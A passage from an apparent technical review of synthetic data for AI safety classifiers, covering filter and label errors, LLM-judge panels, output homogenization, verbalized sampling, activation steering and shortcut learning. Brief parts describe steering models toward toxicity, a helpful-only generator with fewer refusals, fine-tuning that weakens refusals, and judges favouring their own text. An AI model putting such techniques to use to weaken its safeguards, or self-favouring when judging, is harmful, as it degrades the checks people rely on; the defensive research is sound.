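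A high rejection rate can mean that the drafts are too mild or that the filter is too narrow, and someone has to read a sample of the rejected drafts to find out which. In an earlier experiment, *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024) fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on the toxic and the non-toxic texts of six datasets, then filtered the output with a classifier trained on the originals. For one hate-speech dataset, the filter discarded 96% of 42,540 toxic drafts but only 4% of the non-toxic ones. They blame GPT-3's safeguards, which they expect to restrict hateful text more than patronizing text. Yet the filter kept over half of the toxic drafts for two other hate-speech datasets and only 23% of the patronizing ones.

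If refusals remove mainly the most toxic texts and filters mainly the least obvious ones, the final set will be concentrated in between.

### The label requested and the label earned

Some pipelines have no such filter and give each draft the label that its prompt requested. Data from *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) can be used to estimate how often those labels would be wrong. The researchers prompted six models for statements about 34 identity groups, using three negative prompts and three positive or neutral ones, and labelled all the output by hand. With the models' safeguards in place, the 3,672 outputs included 340 hateful texts, 2,051 harmless ones and 1,281 refusals or other non-answers. Half of the outputs, 1,836, were responses to negative prompts. Even if these included all the non-answers and all the hateful texts, only 340 of the remaining 555 texts would be hateful,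 so at least 39% of the texts requested as hateful would have the wrong label.

Errors of this kind in a test set lower the measured recall. If a fifth of the examples labelled as threats are harmless, a guard model that catches 75% of the real threats and flags 5% of the harmless examples has a measured recall of 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 5% = 61%. A narrow filter raises measured recall and labelling by request lowers it, so a team that has checked neither cannot tell whether its figure is too high or too low.

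### Judges from the same families as the writers

Zhang and colleagues labelled each text by a vote of six models rather than by what the prompt had requested. They called a text hateful if at least four models agreed, and 13.9% of the texts met this threshold. Four of the six judges were also among the eight generators, and the other two came from OpenAI and Meta, whose models had written some of the texts. The judges labelled about 4% of the commercial models' texts hateful, compared with 15% to 19% for the open models. The commercial models may have written milder texts, or the judges may have been lenient towards text like their own, and the votes are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Leniency alone does not fit every case, since 15% of Gemma 2's texts were labelled hateful even though Gemma 2 was also a judge.

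In a check against human annotators on 400 texts, the panel agreed with the human majority 87% of the time. It matched them on 98% of the 281 texts where all three annotators agreed, which means it matched the majority on only about 60% of the other 119. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that implicit hate and hate that depends on context remain hard to label, and such texts are likely to be among those the annotators disagreed on.

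The *PersonaHate* corpus also contains 87,602 texts that two or three judges considered hateful, and these count as non-hateful. This can do more damage than discarding them. In the constructed example, suppose a judge labels the 350 rejected veiled threats as harmless and the team keeps them. A guard model trained on them learns to ignore veiled threats. If they are used for testing, a guard model that catches 55% of veiled threats flags about 190 of them, and each counts as a false positive, so a model that misses the same threats as the judge scores better than one that catches them.

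Circular labels can still be useful. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes classifiers trained on consensus labels from multiple models. These classifiers matched ones trained on human labels and, on several measures, beat the individual models that had supplied the labels. A small classifier trained only on *PersonaHate* averaged an F1 of 77.5 out of 100 on four benchmarks, three of which consist of human-written posts. Voting reduces the errors that judges make independently, but not those they share. The survey also warns that synthetic abuse data can carry over or amplify the biases of the models that produce it.

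Using a judge from another model family helps identify doubtful cases but doesn't resolve them. Al Hasan and Biswas had a Llama model and a Qwen model label the same responses. The two gave similar measurements of refusal but disagreed substantially about which of the other responses were harmful. Khorramrouz and Levy found a related weakness when models classified their own responses. The F1 against human labels was 98% for refusals but only 54% for full compliance, which the models often confused with partial refusal.

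### What human review can repair

Having people review the data before use corrects some of these errors. In the constructed example, if reviewers replaced the filter and accepted every threat, the set would again be half explicit and half veiled. But reviewers who see only the 600 drafts that passed the filter will approve them all, and the measured recall will stay at 85%. They also need to read the 400 rejected drafts. This would take one to three and a half hours at the usual pace of commercial moderation and would expose them to the material that synthetic data was meant to spare them.

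A method that takes less work is to read a random sample of the rejected drafts, estimate the pass rate of each kind, and weight each kept text by the inverse of that rate. Weights of 1/0.9 for explicit threats and 1/0.3 for veiled ones restore the even mix, but they reduce the effective sample size from 600 to 450. They recover the mix that the generator wrote, which matches the mix of real threats here only because the example assumes it does.

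Neither review nor weighting can recover a text that the generator never wrote. Review multiplies g(x)[1 − r(x)] by another factor between zero and one, so if that term is zero for some kind of threat, the product stays zero however careful the reviewers are. Weighting fails too, because there is no text to weight.

Reviewers can notice that a group is missing and ask for more texts about it. Zhang and colleagues set quotas of 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless texts per group, and 32 of their 34 groups had enough hateful texts to meet the quota. Quotas help with gaps that someone has thought to count, but they do not change which generators wrote the texts or which kinds of hate are missing within a group. Filling those gaps requires different prompts, more real examples, or a generator with fewer refusals, such as the helpful-only model that Anthropic used.

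Reading drafts one at a time also makes repetition hard to see. *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) attributes the weaker results of detoxification models trained on generated text mainly to the text's narrow vocabulary of insults.

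## Why generated examples resemble one another

Homogenization is the loss of variety across a set of examples, and it can occur even when each example is vivid and uses a rich vocabulary. A reviewer could read 300 generated threats one at a time, approve them all, and not notice that 200 come from a jealous former partner. Homogenization reduces the information in a sparse category and can also distort the mix of threats.

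### Two measures of variety across a set

The compression ratio relies on the fact that compression programs shorten repeated strings. If D is all the texts joined into one file,

$$\mathrm{CR}(D)=\frac{\text{size of }D}{\text{size of }D\text{ after compression}}$$

A higher ratio means more repetition. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends the ratio because it is quick to compute and agrees with most slower counts of repeated phrases, but warns that it depends on text length. The ratio was 2.62 for a sample of 500 news articles averaging about 450 words, but 2.37 for the first three sentences of the same articles, so the articles look more varied when shortened. A fair comparison therefore needs texts of similar length. Truncating every text to the length of the shortest is a crude way to achieve this, and it discards data.

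Mean embedding distance compares meanings instead of strings. For n texts with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, it is

$$d = 1-\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

One diversity score, based on pairwise similarity between embeddings, is 0 if all the embeddings point the same way and close to 1 if the texts have nothing in common. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* found that scores based on pairwise similarity still depend on length, though less than scores based on vocabulary do.

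Generated examples can become more varied in wording while becoming more similar in meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared training stages of the open model family Olmo 3 in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* On a story-writing task, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model, which has only learned to predict text, to 0.80 for the finished reasoning model. Mean embedding distance, which measures how much the stories differ in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A team that checked only for repeated phrases would have missed this increase in similarity.

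### Decoding, training and repeated prompts

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a decoding rule chooses among them. Most rules favour likely tokens. Suppose that partway through a threat, the model gives 72% to a continuation that makes it explicit, 20% to one that makes it conditional and 8% to one that makes it veiled. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so at T = 0.5 the shares become 92%, 7% and 1%. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely options until their combined probability reaches p. With the original probabilities and p = 0.9, it removes the veiled continuation.

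Developers can easily change these settings, but they explain only part of the similarity. Karouzos and colleagues used the same settings at every stage of training. The mean embedding distance over 15 tasks still fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 for two finished versions, so something in the later training had narrowed the output.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the narrowing to the people whose preferences train the models. Psychologists have long found that people like familiar, easily read text. If annotators share this typicality bias, the reward that a model learns from their choices is

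$$R(y)=u(y)+\alpha\log p_0(y)+\text{noise}$$

where u(y) is the real quality of answer y to a given prompt and p₀(y) is the base model's probability for that answer. To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that annotators had rated equally correct. Annotators still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model measured typicality.

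Preference training maximizes this reward minus β times the model's divergence from the base model. The best possible result is a model that writes answer y with probability p*(y), where

$$p^*(y)\propto p_0(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{u(y)/\beta}\quad\text{with}\quad\gamma=1+\alpha/\beta$$

If several answers are equally good, only the first factor distinguishes them, and a γ above 1 favours the typical ones. With γ = 2, shares of 72%, 20% and 8% again become 92%, 7% and 1%. The estimates of α are better evidence for the direction of this effect than for its size, because the researchers fitted them to per-token probabilities, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Annotators seldom compare threats, so the claim that the bias narrows harmful text in the same way is an extrapolation.

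Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, also reduces variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the variety of poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model as mean embedding distance, expressed as a percentage. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after preference training, so about 70% of the loss occurred before preference training.

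The example answers used in training may explain the earlier loss of variety. One version of Olmo 3 learned from reasoning written by just two other models and lost 62% of the base model's variety at this stage. Another version started from that narrowed model and trained on answers from more sources. It recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety, then lost much of this again in preference training. Karouzos and colleagues could not separate the effect of the data from the effect of retraining an already narrowed model. The comparison is still consistent with a case cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), in which researchers traced one model's habit of writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its training data.

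Sending the same prompt repeatedly produces similar examples because each call draws from the same narrow distribution. Qwen3 answers "Wednesday" about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday, according to the LessWrong post *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*. Rewriting different texts with one instruction has a similar result. *Lost in the Request* (2026), which tests email assistants with reworded requests, reports that a model given one rewriting instruction reused a stock opening across items. The resulting set tested one phrasing rather than the style it was supposed to represent.

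### Similarity within and between models

The largest study of such repetition, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. It took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as writing a motto for a self-help page, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity between the answers' embeddings exceeded 0.8.

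Answers from different models were nearly as similar. Average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto word for word. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. Jiang and colleagues conclude that combining models may not provide real variety.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Their main objection is that the baseline, a similarity of about 0.11, comes from answers to unrelated requests, whereas any two answers to the same request share a topic and format. They therefore measured the similarity between answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, using either clustering or a language model to identify the ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20%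 to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The original answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than when the baseline is unrelated text.

They also disputed the original study's best-known example, in which metaphors about time appeared to form two groups, rivers and weavers. Of 2,150 original answers, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. Of the answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so these river shares are probably higher than the top image's share for a typical topic.

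Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of crowdworker answers but abandoned it because they suspected that language models had written most of them. People might also usually compare time to a river, in which case the models' concentration on that answer would be accurate. In a harm category, similarity among generated examples introduces bias only if the target distribution is more varied, which is hard to check with 20 real examples. Both studies used harmless requests, so neither shows how concentrated generated threats are.

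### What 300 similar prompts are worth

Similar examples make a score less precise than their number suggests. If a test set has n prompts in equal groups of m, and the results within a group have correlation ρ, its effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

A test set might contain 300 generated threats, 30 from each of 10 templates. The correlation ρ measures how much more alike the guard model's successes and failures are within a template than between templates. If ρ = 0.2, the effective sample size is 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) = 300 / 6.8, so the 300 threats estimate recall about as precisely as 44 independent ones. For a measured recall of 75%, the 95% interval is roughly 61% to 85%, compared with 70% to 80% for 300 independent threats.

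Generating more threats from the same templates barely increases the effective sample size. With 3,000 threats it is 49, and it can never exceed 50, the number of templates divided by ρ. Using 100 templates with three threats each would raise it to 214 with only 300 threats.

Results can vary a great deal between templates. *AfriSyCo* (2026) used three families of prompts to test how assertive wording affects models' answers. The effects were 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 percentage points. An interval that allowed for differences between families ran from 20.7 to 42.0 points, much wider than one that ignored them.

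The effective sample size measures precision, not bias. The earlier guard model catches 90% of explicit threats and 50% of veiled ones, for a true recall of 70%. If eight of the ten templates are explicit, its measured recall will be around 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. A hundred templates in the same proportions would narrow the interval around 82%. Only changing the proportions, which requires some knowledge of real threats, would move the estimate towards 70%.

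### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which changes the prompt. The user requests five jokes with the probability of each, instead of one joke, and can restrict the request to improbable ones. They argue that a model's most typical answer is one stock joke when the request is for a single joke, but a varied list when the request is for a distribution. *CogGym* (2026) independently supports the idea that models describe variety better than they produce it. It compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to psychological experiments with human answers. On text tasks, the median divergence from the human distribution was 0.29 when the researchers sampled the model ten times and 0.11 when they asked it to state the distribution.

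In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the mean embedding distance of ordinary prompts. On the fully trained Tulu model, it kept the score near 30%, about two-thirds of the base model's. The table shows that human raters also noticed the difference. The last row gives small models' average accuracy on three mathematics tests after training on 1,000 generated problems. Without this training, they averaged 32.8%.

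| Measure | One answer per prompt | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated variety of poems (1–4) | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Rated variety of stories (1–4) | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Rated variety of jokes (1–4) | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Accuracy after training on the problems | 30.6% | 34.3% | 36.1% |

Models trained on problems generated one at a time did slightly worse than models given no extra training. Asking for a list accounts for nearly all the gain on jokes and two-thirds of the gain in mathematics, so asking for probabilities contributes less than the headline comparison implies. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), requests for all valid answers that also asked for probabilities changed the coverage of 100-answer lists by between −6 and +6 points, depending on the model and where the instruction appeared.

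More variety can also reduce quality. *Creative Priming* (2026) found that verbalized sampling gave more varied output than the paper's own method on all four models tested. On two GPT models, however, an automatic judge scored that output below ordinary answers, for example 83.2 against 90.6. In a harm category, a similar loss of quality might produce drafts that no longer fit the label.

The most relevant result for safety data comes from *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which generates test scenarios for AI agents that operate computers. It uses entropy to measure how evenly the scenarios are spread across strategies. Using several rounds of verbalized sampling instead of a single ordinary request raised the entropy from 0.88 to 1.84 for Claude 4.5 Opus and from 1.03 to 1.47 for o4-mini. More varied scenarios can still differ from real usage. Even if verbalized sampling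 fully restored the base model's variety, the threats would follow their frequencies in its training text, which may differ from those on a particular product.

### Activation steering

Activation steering makes harmful examples by changing a model's internal state as it writes. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, tested whether the results are useful for training safety classifiers. They chose four concepts: toxicity, hallucination (invented facts), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and unfaithfulness (claims that a supplied document does not support). For each, they took 128 pairs of texts, one with the fault and one without, and derived a vector v that separates the two in the model's activations. In the simplest of their four methods, v is the average difference between the activations for the two texts in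 each pair. During generation they replaced each activation h with h + λv, where a larger λ means stronger steering.

They first varied the steering strength λ over ten values in two sizes of the open model OLMo 2, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Stronger steering made the fault more evident and the text less coherent. It also lowered variety across the set, measured by the inverse of the compression ratio, in seven of the eight combinations of concept and model, with correlations as strong as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy in the smaller model, at +0.73. Vocabulary variety within each text hardly changed for toxicity and unfaithfulness, so reading individual texts would not have revealed the loss. Steering also changed the length of the texts, which affects the compression ratio. Truncating the texts to the median length reduced this effect but did not remove it.

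The researchers then replaced all the faulty examples in each training set with steered text from the smaller model, keeping the original faultless examples. They trained a classifier on the result and tested it on the original test data. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random faulty example above a random faultless one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Prompted data came from instructions designed to elicit the fault.

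| Concept | Original examples | Prompted examples | Best steered examples | Steered runs that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

In these 112 runs, the researchers steered every layer of the model. In another 24 runs on unfaithfulness, they steered one layer at a time, and 12 of those beat prompting. In total, 41 of the 136 runs beat prompting.

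The best steered result is the highest of 28 test scores, while prompting had only one attempt per concept, so the comparison favours steering. When the configuration is chosen by validation score instead, steering still scores higher than prompting on sycophancy (0.771) and unfaithfulness (about 0.69) but slightly lower on hallucination. A team would therefore need some real examples to choose a good setting, in addition to the 128 pairs, and a category with only 20 examples has too few for either purpose.

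Data that showed the fault more clearly tended to train worse classifiers. Across the 28 all-layer runs for each concept, steering success correlated with the classifier's AUROC at −0.41 for sycophancy and −0.57 for unfaithfulness. Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing settings by the harmonic mean of success, coherence and variety, which is high only if all three are. With variety measured by distinct word sequences, this mean correlated with AUROC at +0.43 for sycophancy and +0.27 for unfaithfulness, compared with +0.38 and −0.05 without the variety term. The improvement is modest, and because strong steering damages coherence and variety together, the experiment does not isolate the harm from lost variety.

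### Generators, seeds and deduplication

Using several generators adds less variety than their number suggests. If 15 models all write mostly river metaphors, their pooled answers will still be mostly river metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues got more variety by changing the prompt. When they asked each of the same 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective rank of the pooled answers (roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings vary) rose from 44 to 120. Among answers that a model could classify, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, so part of the added variety may be in wording.

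The evidence for varied seeds is stronger, although it comes from mathematics. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, generated seven sets of school mathematics problems, nearly equal in size, by rewriting between 0.1% and 10% of the problems in an existing dataset. When there were fewer seeds, they used each one more often. They then trained a small model on each set. Test accuracy correlated at 0.97 with a score for how evenly the set covered the range of problems. A score for how closely individual problems resembled the reference problems did not predict higher accuracy. A set that used every original problem as a seed once gave better results than the original problems. Seeds are hard to obtain for a sparse category. The original dataset has about 7,500 problems, so 20 seeds would be under 0.3% of it, near the bottom of the range tested.

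Deduplication removes texts that match or nearly match others. None of these studies measured its effect separately, but the formula for effective sample size gives a rough estimate. If each of the ten templates had produced 30 identical threats, ρ would be 1 and the effective sample size would be 10 with or without the copies. If the threats are only similar, with ρ = 0.2, cutting each template from 30 threats to three lowers the effective sample size from 44 to 21, because the discarded threats contained some information. Deduplication mainly saves labelling time and stops a repeated threat from dominating training. It also changes the mix of threats, which is an improvement only if the generator wrote the repeated kind more often than real people do.

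## What synthetic examples do to a model trained on them

Whether synthetic examples improve a guard model depends largely on how many real examples it already has. The measured improvement also depends on the test set, because a classifier trained on generated text may do well on generated text and poorly on what people write.

### Training with no real examples

Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic vs. Gold*, trained small classifiers to detect cyberbullying among children. Such messages are hard to collect because much of the bullying happens in closed groups and parents have to consent. The researchers used 2,192 WhatsApp messages that pre-adolescents wrote while role-playing bullying cases, so the text is human but not spontaneous. They set aside 439 of these messages for testing, of which 30.3% were harmful. Three language models then wrote conversations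 about the same cases.

| Training data | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,753 human-written messages | 81.5% | 77.0 |
| The same messages with labels from Llama 3.3 | 79.1% | 73.5 |
| A fifth of the human-written messages | 73.7% | 67.7 |
| Llama's messages, equal number | 73.4% | 63.3 |
| Llama's messages, twice the number | 75.8% | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o's messages, twice the number | 70.4% | 45.2 |
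| Grok 2's messages, twice the number | 54.2% | 53.7 |
| None (always answering "harmless") | 69.7% | 41.1 |

A classifier trained on Llama's messages scored 75.8%, and one trained on human-written messages scored 81.5%. Kazemi and colleagues describe these scores as close, but a classifier that never flags anything scores 69.7%, so Llama's messages gave only about half the improvement that the human-written ones did. By macro-F1, training on about 3,500 of Llama's messages worked about as well as training on roughly 350 human-written ones.

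Most of the loss came from the synthetic text rather than the labels. Replacing the human labels with Llama's lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, while replacing both the labels and the messages lowered it by 8.1 points with a training set of the same size. A team with real messages but nobody to label them would therefore do better to have a model label them than write new ones.

GPT-4o was the best of the three models at recognizing bullying, classifying 83.1% of the test messages correctly, yet a classifier trained on conversations it wrote hardly ever flagged anything. The classifier trained on Grok's conversations must have flagged at least a fifth of the harmless messages, because missed bullying alone cannot explain all its errors. Synthetic validation data would not have exposed either failure, since accuracy on it often exceeded 90%, while accuracy on human-written validation data usually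 stayed below 83%.

### Adding synthetic examples to a few real ones

Most teams with a sparse category have some real examples to start from. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adding 100 generated examples raised accuracy or F1 by 3 to 26 points on several classification tasks where real data was limited. It also notes that models trained on synthetic examples usually perform worse than models trained on the same number of real ones.

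Casula and Tonelli, in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, compared generation with simpler ways to enlarge a small dataset. They started with 1,000 real social-media posts and had six open models write new ones, each under four set-ups. They kept up to 30,000 of the 100,000 drafts from each set-up, using only drafts that passed a classifier trained on the 1,000 real posts. For comparison, they repeated the real posts until there were 31,000 and, separately, made 30,000 altered copies by replacing words with synonyms or by inserting, swapping or deleting words at random. The table gives F1 for the hateful class on held-out real posts, averaged over five runs.

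| Group concerned | 1,000 real posts | Real posts repeated | Random word edits | Best of 24 generated sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | .635 | .652 | .687 | .682 |
| Race | .696 | .740 | .771 | .768 |
| Origin | .497 | .568 | .582 | .578 |
| Sexuality | .756 | .787 | .806 | .801 |
| Religion | .485 | .571 | .601 | .589 |
| Disability | .698 | .732 | .799 | .791 |
| Age | .545 | .555 | .589 | .620 |

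Word edits scored highest for every group except age. The margins are smaller than the variation between runs, but the last column shows the highest of 24 test scores for each group, which favours generation. On HateCheck, which consists of sentences people wrote from templates, word edits beat the best generated set by 10 to 25 points for every group. For origin and religion, repetition alone produced most of the gain, although it left the score over all posts unchanged.

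Synthetic posts did not have to be realistic to help. In one set-up, few-shot prompting of the older model T5, annotators judged every sampled post to be nonsense. Adding posts from this set-up to the training data still raised F1 for the hateful class from .652 to .700, close to the .709 from the best generated set. Casula and Tonelli suggest that word edits work because small disturbances make a classifier more robust. The nonsense posts may have helped in a similar way. If so, part of the benefit of generated data comes from added robustness rather than from information about hate.

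Naming a group in the prompt did not reliably produce examples about that group. When the prompt asked for a post about a particular group, between 36% and 72% of the sampled posts were about it, depending on the set-up. A team filling a sparse category this way should check how many of the new examples belong in it.

### Adding them to many real ones

Markov and colleagues had a large set of carefully labelled texts and generated twice as many synthetic ones. They gave each synthetic text the label its prompt requested or the label shared by the examples in its prompt. Adding these texts to the training data made the model worse. Two-thirds of the combined set was synthetic, so if a fifth of the synthetic labels were wrong, those errors would affect about 13% of all labels.

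The same team's 69,000 template sentences did improve the classifier. Their labels were correct by construction, and they addressed a known fault. Markov and colleagues suspect that noise in the larger synthetic set interfered with the model's training, and they point out that many studies of synthetic data used only a handful of real labels or none. Similarly, human-written data from public datasets helped them build the first version of the classifier but could do harm once they had enough well-labelled production data. Any data, synthetic or human-written, can have this effect if it fits the target distribution less well than the existing examples.

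### *PersonaHate* and its generated benchmark

Zhang and colleagues used synthetic examples to cover many sparse categories at once. To vary the *PersonaHate* texts, they had GPT-4o describe the likely writers of about 306,000 hostile posts from 4chan's politics board, removed near-duplicates, and added 200,000 general character descriptions. They then chose 2,285 characters as different from one another as possible. The training set includes none of the 4chan posts. It has 67,452 texts about 34 identity groups, and half of the texts are hateful.

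Training Llama 3.1 8B on this set raised its average F1 over four benchmarks from 70.7% to 78.4%. Three of the benchmarks consist of social-media posts, but the fourth, HateBenchSet, consists of text generated by language models. The next table reports the two kinds of benchmark separately. The last four models in the table had already been trained on toxic or hateful text.

| Model | Average F1 before | Change on generated benchmark | Average change on three human-written benchmarks |
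|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | +7.5 | +7.7 |
| Detoxify-BERT | 71.1 | +11.4 | +2.0 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 71.4 | +9.0 | +0.7 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 75.2 | +8.4 | 0.0 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 78.5 | +4.4 | −0.8 |

Llama improved as much on human posts as on generated ones, so it learned something that carries over to real hate speech. Before this training, however, it was working from a prompt alone, and the experiment does not show what an equal number of real posts would have achieved. The four existing detectors improved almost entirely on the generated benchmark. They may have learned to handle the style of generated text, or benefited from the list of 34 groups that *PersonaHate* and HateBenchSet share.

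Other runs, with the classifier DeBERTa-v3, tested whether variety matters apart from size. With 10,000 examples from one generator about five groups, average F1 was 72.4%. Spreading the same number of examples across all 34 groups raised it to 74.7%, and using eight generators for the original five groups raised it to 76.4%. Using eight generators improved results on every human-written benchmark, by 2.0 to 8.3 points. With a single generator, it took 51,000 examples across all the groups to reach 76.5%. More examples and more groups did not always help, since 20,000 examples from eight generators about ten groups gave only 74.3%. For some runs, the figures in the paper's text differ from those in its tables, but the ranking is the same.

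Zhang and colleagues found that generating examples only for a classifier's weak group helped, but training on the full synthetic set helped more. They tested 12 weak groups with a very small model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. About 2,000 examples of the group in question raised average F1 from 28.1% to 55.6%, while the full set raised it to 79.9% and was better for all 12 groups. The full set was more than 30 times larger, so its advantage could reflect its breadth, its size or both, and the models were tested only on the generated benchmark.

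The experiment closest to filling a truly sparse category used 540 synthetic examples about six emerging topics, including hate against older people and hate related to vaccines. On a separate benchmark for these topics, Llama's F1 rose from 61.0% to 76.7%, and two existing detectors gained 6.7 and 11.6 points. This experiment also lacked a comparison with 540 real examples or with word edits.

### Effects on assistants

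Synthetic data also changes models that write answers. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) fine-tuned the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on answers to ordinary questions, written by people, by Llama models only, or by four different models. It measured the predictability of the results by perplexity, which is low when a text is easy for a model to predict. The original 8-billion-parameter model's answers had an average perplexity of 1.30 when scored by that same model. The figure was 1.26 after fine-tuning on the same model's answers, 1.38 after fine-tuning on answers from four small models, and 2.68 after fine-tuning on human answers. Mixing models therefore prevented further narrowing, but the results were still much less varied than with human data.

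The source of the training answers also affected how the models judged text. When the small Llama compared news summaries, its preference for its own summaries over others' was 0.258, on a scale where 0 means no preference. This fell to 0.193 after training on one model's answers, 0.159 after training on four models' answers, and about zero after training on human answers. A developer who uses a fine-tuned model to label synthetic examples may therefore get more lenient labels if that model was trained on other models' text.

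Fine-tuning on any of the three sources weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests, even though the training questions were ordinary. Training on human answers tended to lower the quality of the models' responses to these requests more than training on synthetic answers did. Whether one source or several worked better depended on the size of the source models. Another Llama model graded harmfulness and quality without a human check, so these findings are less certain than the perplexity figures.

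### Shortcut learning

A classifier learns any feature that predicts the label in its training data, even one unrelated to harm. If most harmful examples are synthetic and most harmless ones are real, the generator's style predicts the label, and the classifier can use that style as a shortcut.

Let σ₁ be the synthetic share among the harmful training examples and σ₀ the share among the harmless ones. Suppose the classifier can recognize generated text and treats style and content as independent evidence. By Bayes' rule, style then multiplies the odds of harm by

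$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}\ \text{ if the text looks generated,}\qquad \frac{1-\sigma_1}{1-\sigma_0}\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

In the constructed threats category, a team might add 380 generated threats to its 20 real ones and train against 400 harmless prompts, of which 20 are generated. Looking generated then multiplies the odds that a prompt is a threat by 19, and looking human-written divides them by 19. If a real threat's content alone gives odds of 10 to 1 (91%), its human-written style lowers them to 10 to 19 (34%), and the guard model misses it. A harmless message that a user has polished with a chatbot can go from 9% to 66%. Both errors come from the model's use of style as a shortcut, and neither would appear on a test set built like the training set.

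If the synthetic share is the same in both classes, both factors equal 1. *HaloGuard 1.0*, whose pipeline pairs harmful prompts with harmless counterparts, reports that an early version of its training data included translations of only the harmful prompts. The resulting guard model rated a Chinese sentence about nice weather as almost certainly unsafe, because it had learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. The team then translated both members of each pair. It also applies role-play framings, encodings and similar disguises to both, so that these do not reveal the label. However, equal shares only prevent features common to all generated text from predicting the label, and a generator may still write harmful and harmless prompts in different styles.

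Research on false news provides more direct evidence about the style of generated text. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) found that detectors often classified truthful text written by language models as fake. Adding model-paraphrased real news to the training data reduced this bias. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) reports that other researchers lowered detectors' F1 by up to 38% by having a model rewrite false stories in the style of reputable outlets. These detectors judge truthfulness, and a guard model may rely less on style if its categories have a more distinctive vocabulary.

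Synthetic data does not always make a model rely more on a shortcut. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) tested models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A known shortcut is to answer "follows" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This pattern appeared in 3.9% of the synthetic "follows" examples and 1.6% of the human-written ones. But when it appeared, "follows" was the right label about 92% of the time in the synthetic data and 90% in the human-written data, so the pattern was hardly more predictive of the label. Training on the synthetic data did not consistently increase models' reliance on the shortcut. When Zhang and Pavlick selected synthetic examples so that the pattern always matched the label, accuracy on sentences designed to expose the shortcut fell towards zero.

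Developers can look for shortcuts before deployment. Markov and colleagues removed words from training texts one at a time until the predicted score fell below 0.8, to find the words the model depended on. *UNMASK* (2026) also covers patterns of structure and format. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a true-or-false test that a program can run on any text. Another model then edits the pattern in texts to see whether the classifier's answer changes. Both methods find only the patterns they test, so Deshpande and colleagues recommend validating detectors on an independent collection of real harmful text.

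It is also possible to discourage shortcuts during training. For their mixture of public and production data, Markov and colleagues added a critic, a small network that tries to tell from the classifier's internal features which source a text came from. The classifier minimizes

$$L_c+\lambda\max_{\text{critic}} L_d,$$

where L_c is its ordinary classification error and L_d is the difference between the critic's average scores for the two sources. It therefore learns features that look alike in both. The critic needs no harm labels, so unlabelled traffic is enough, and the method improved results on production data. Using it on a filled category would carry a risk. If half the synthetic examples are harmful but almost none of the traffic is, harmfulness itself distinguishes the sources, and the penalty pushes the classifier to ignore it.

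### Changed base rates

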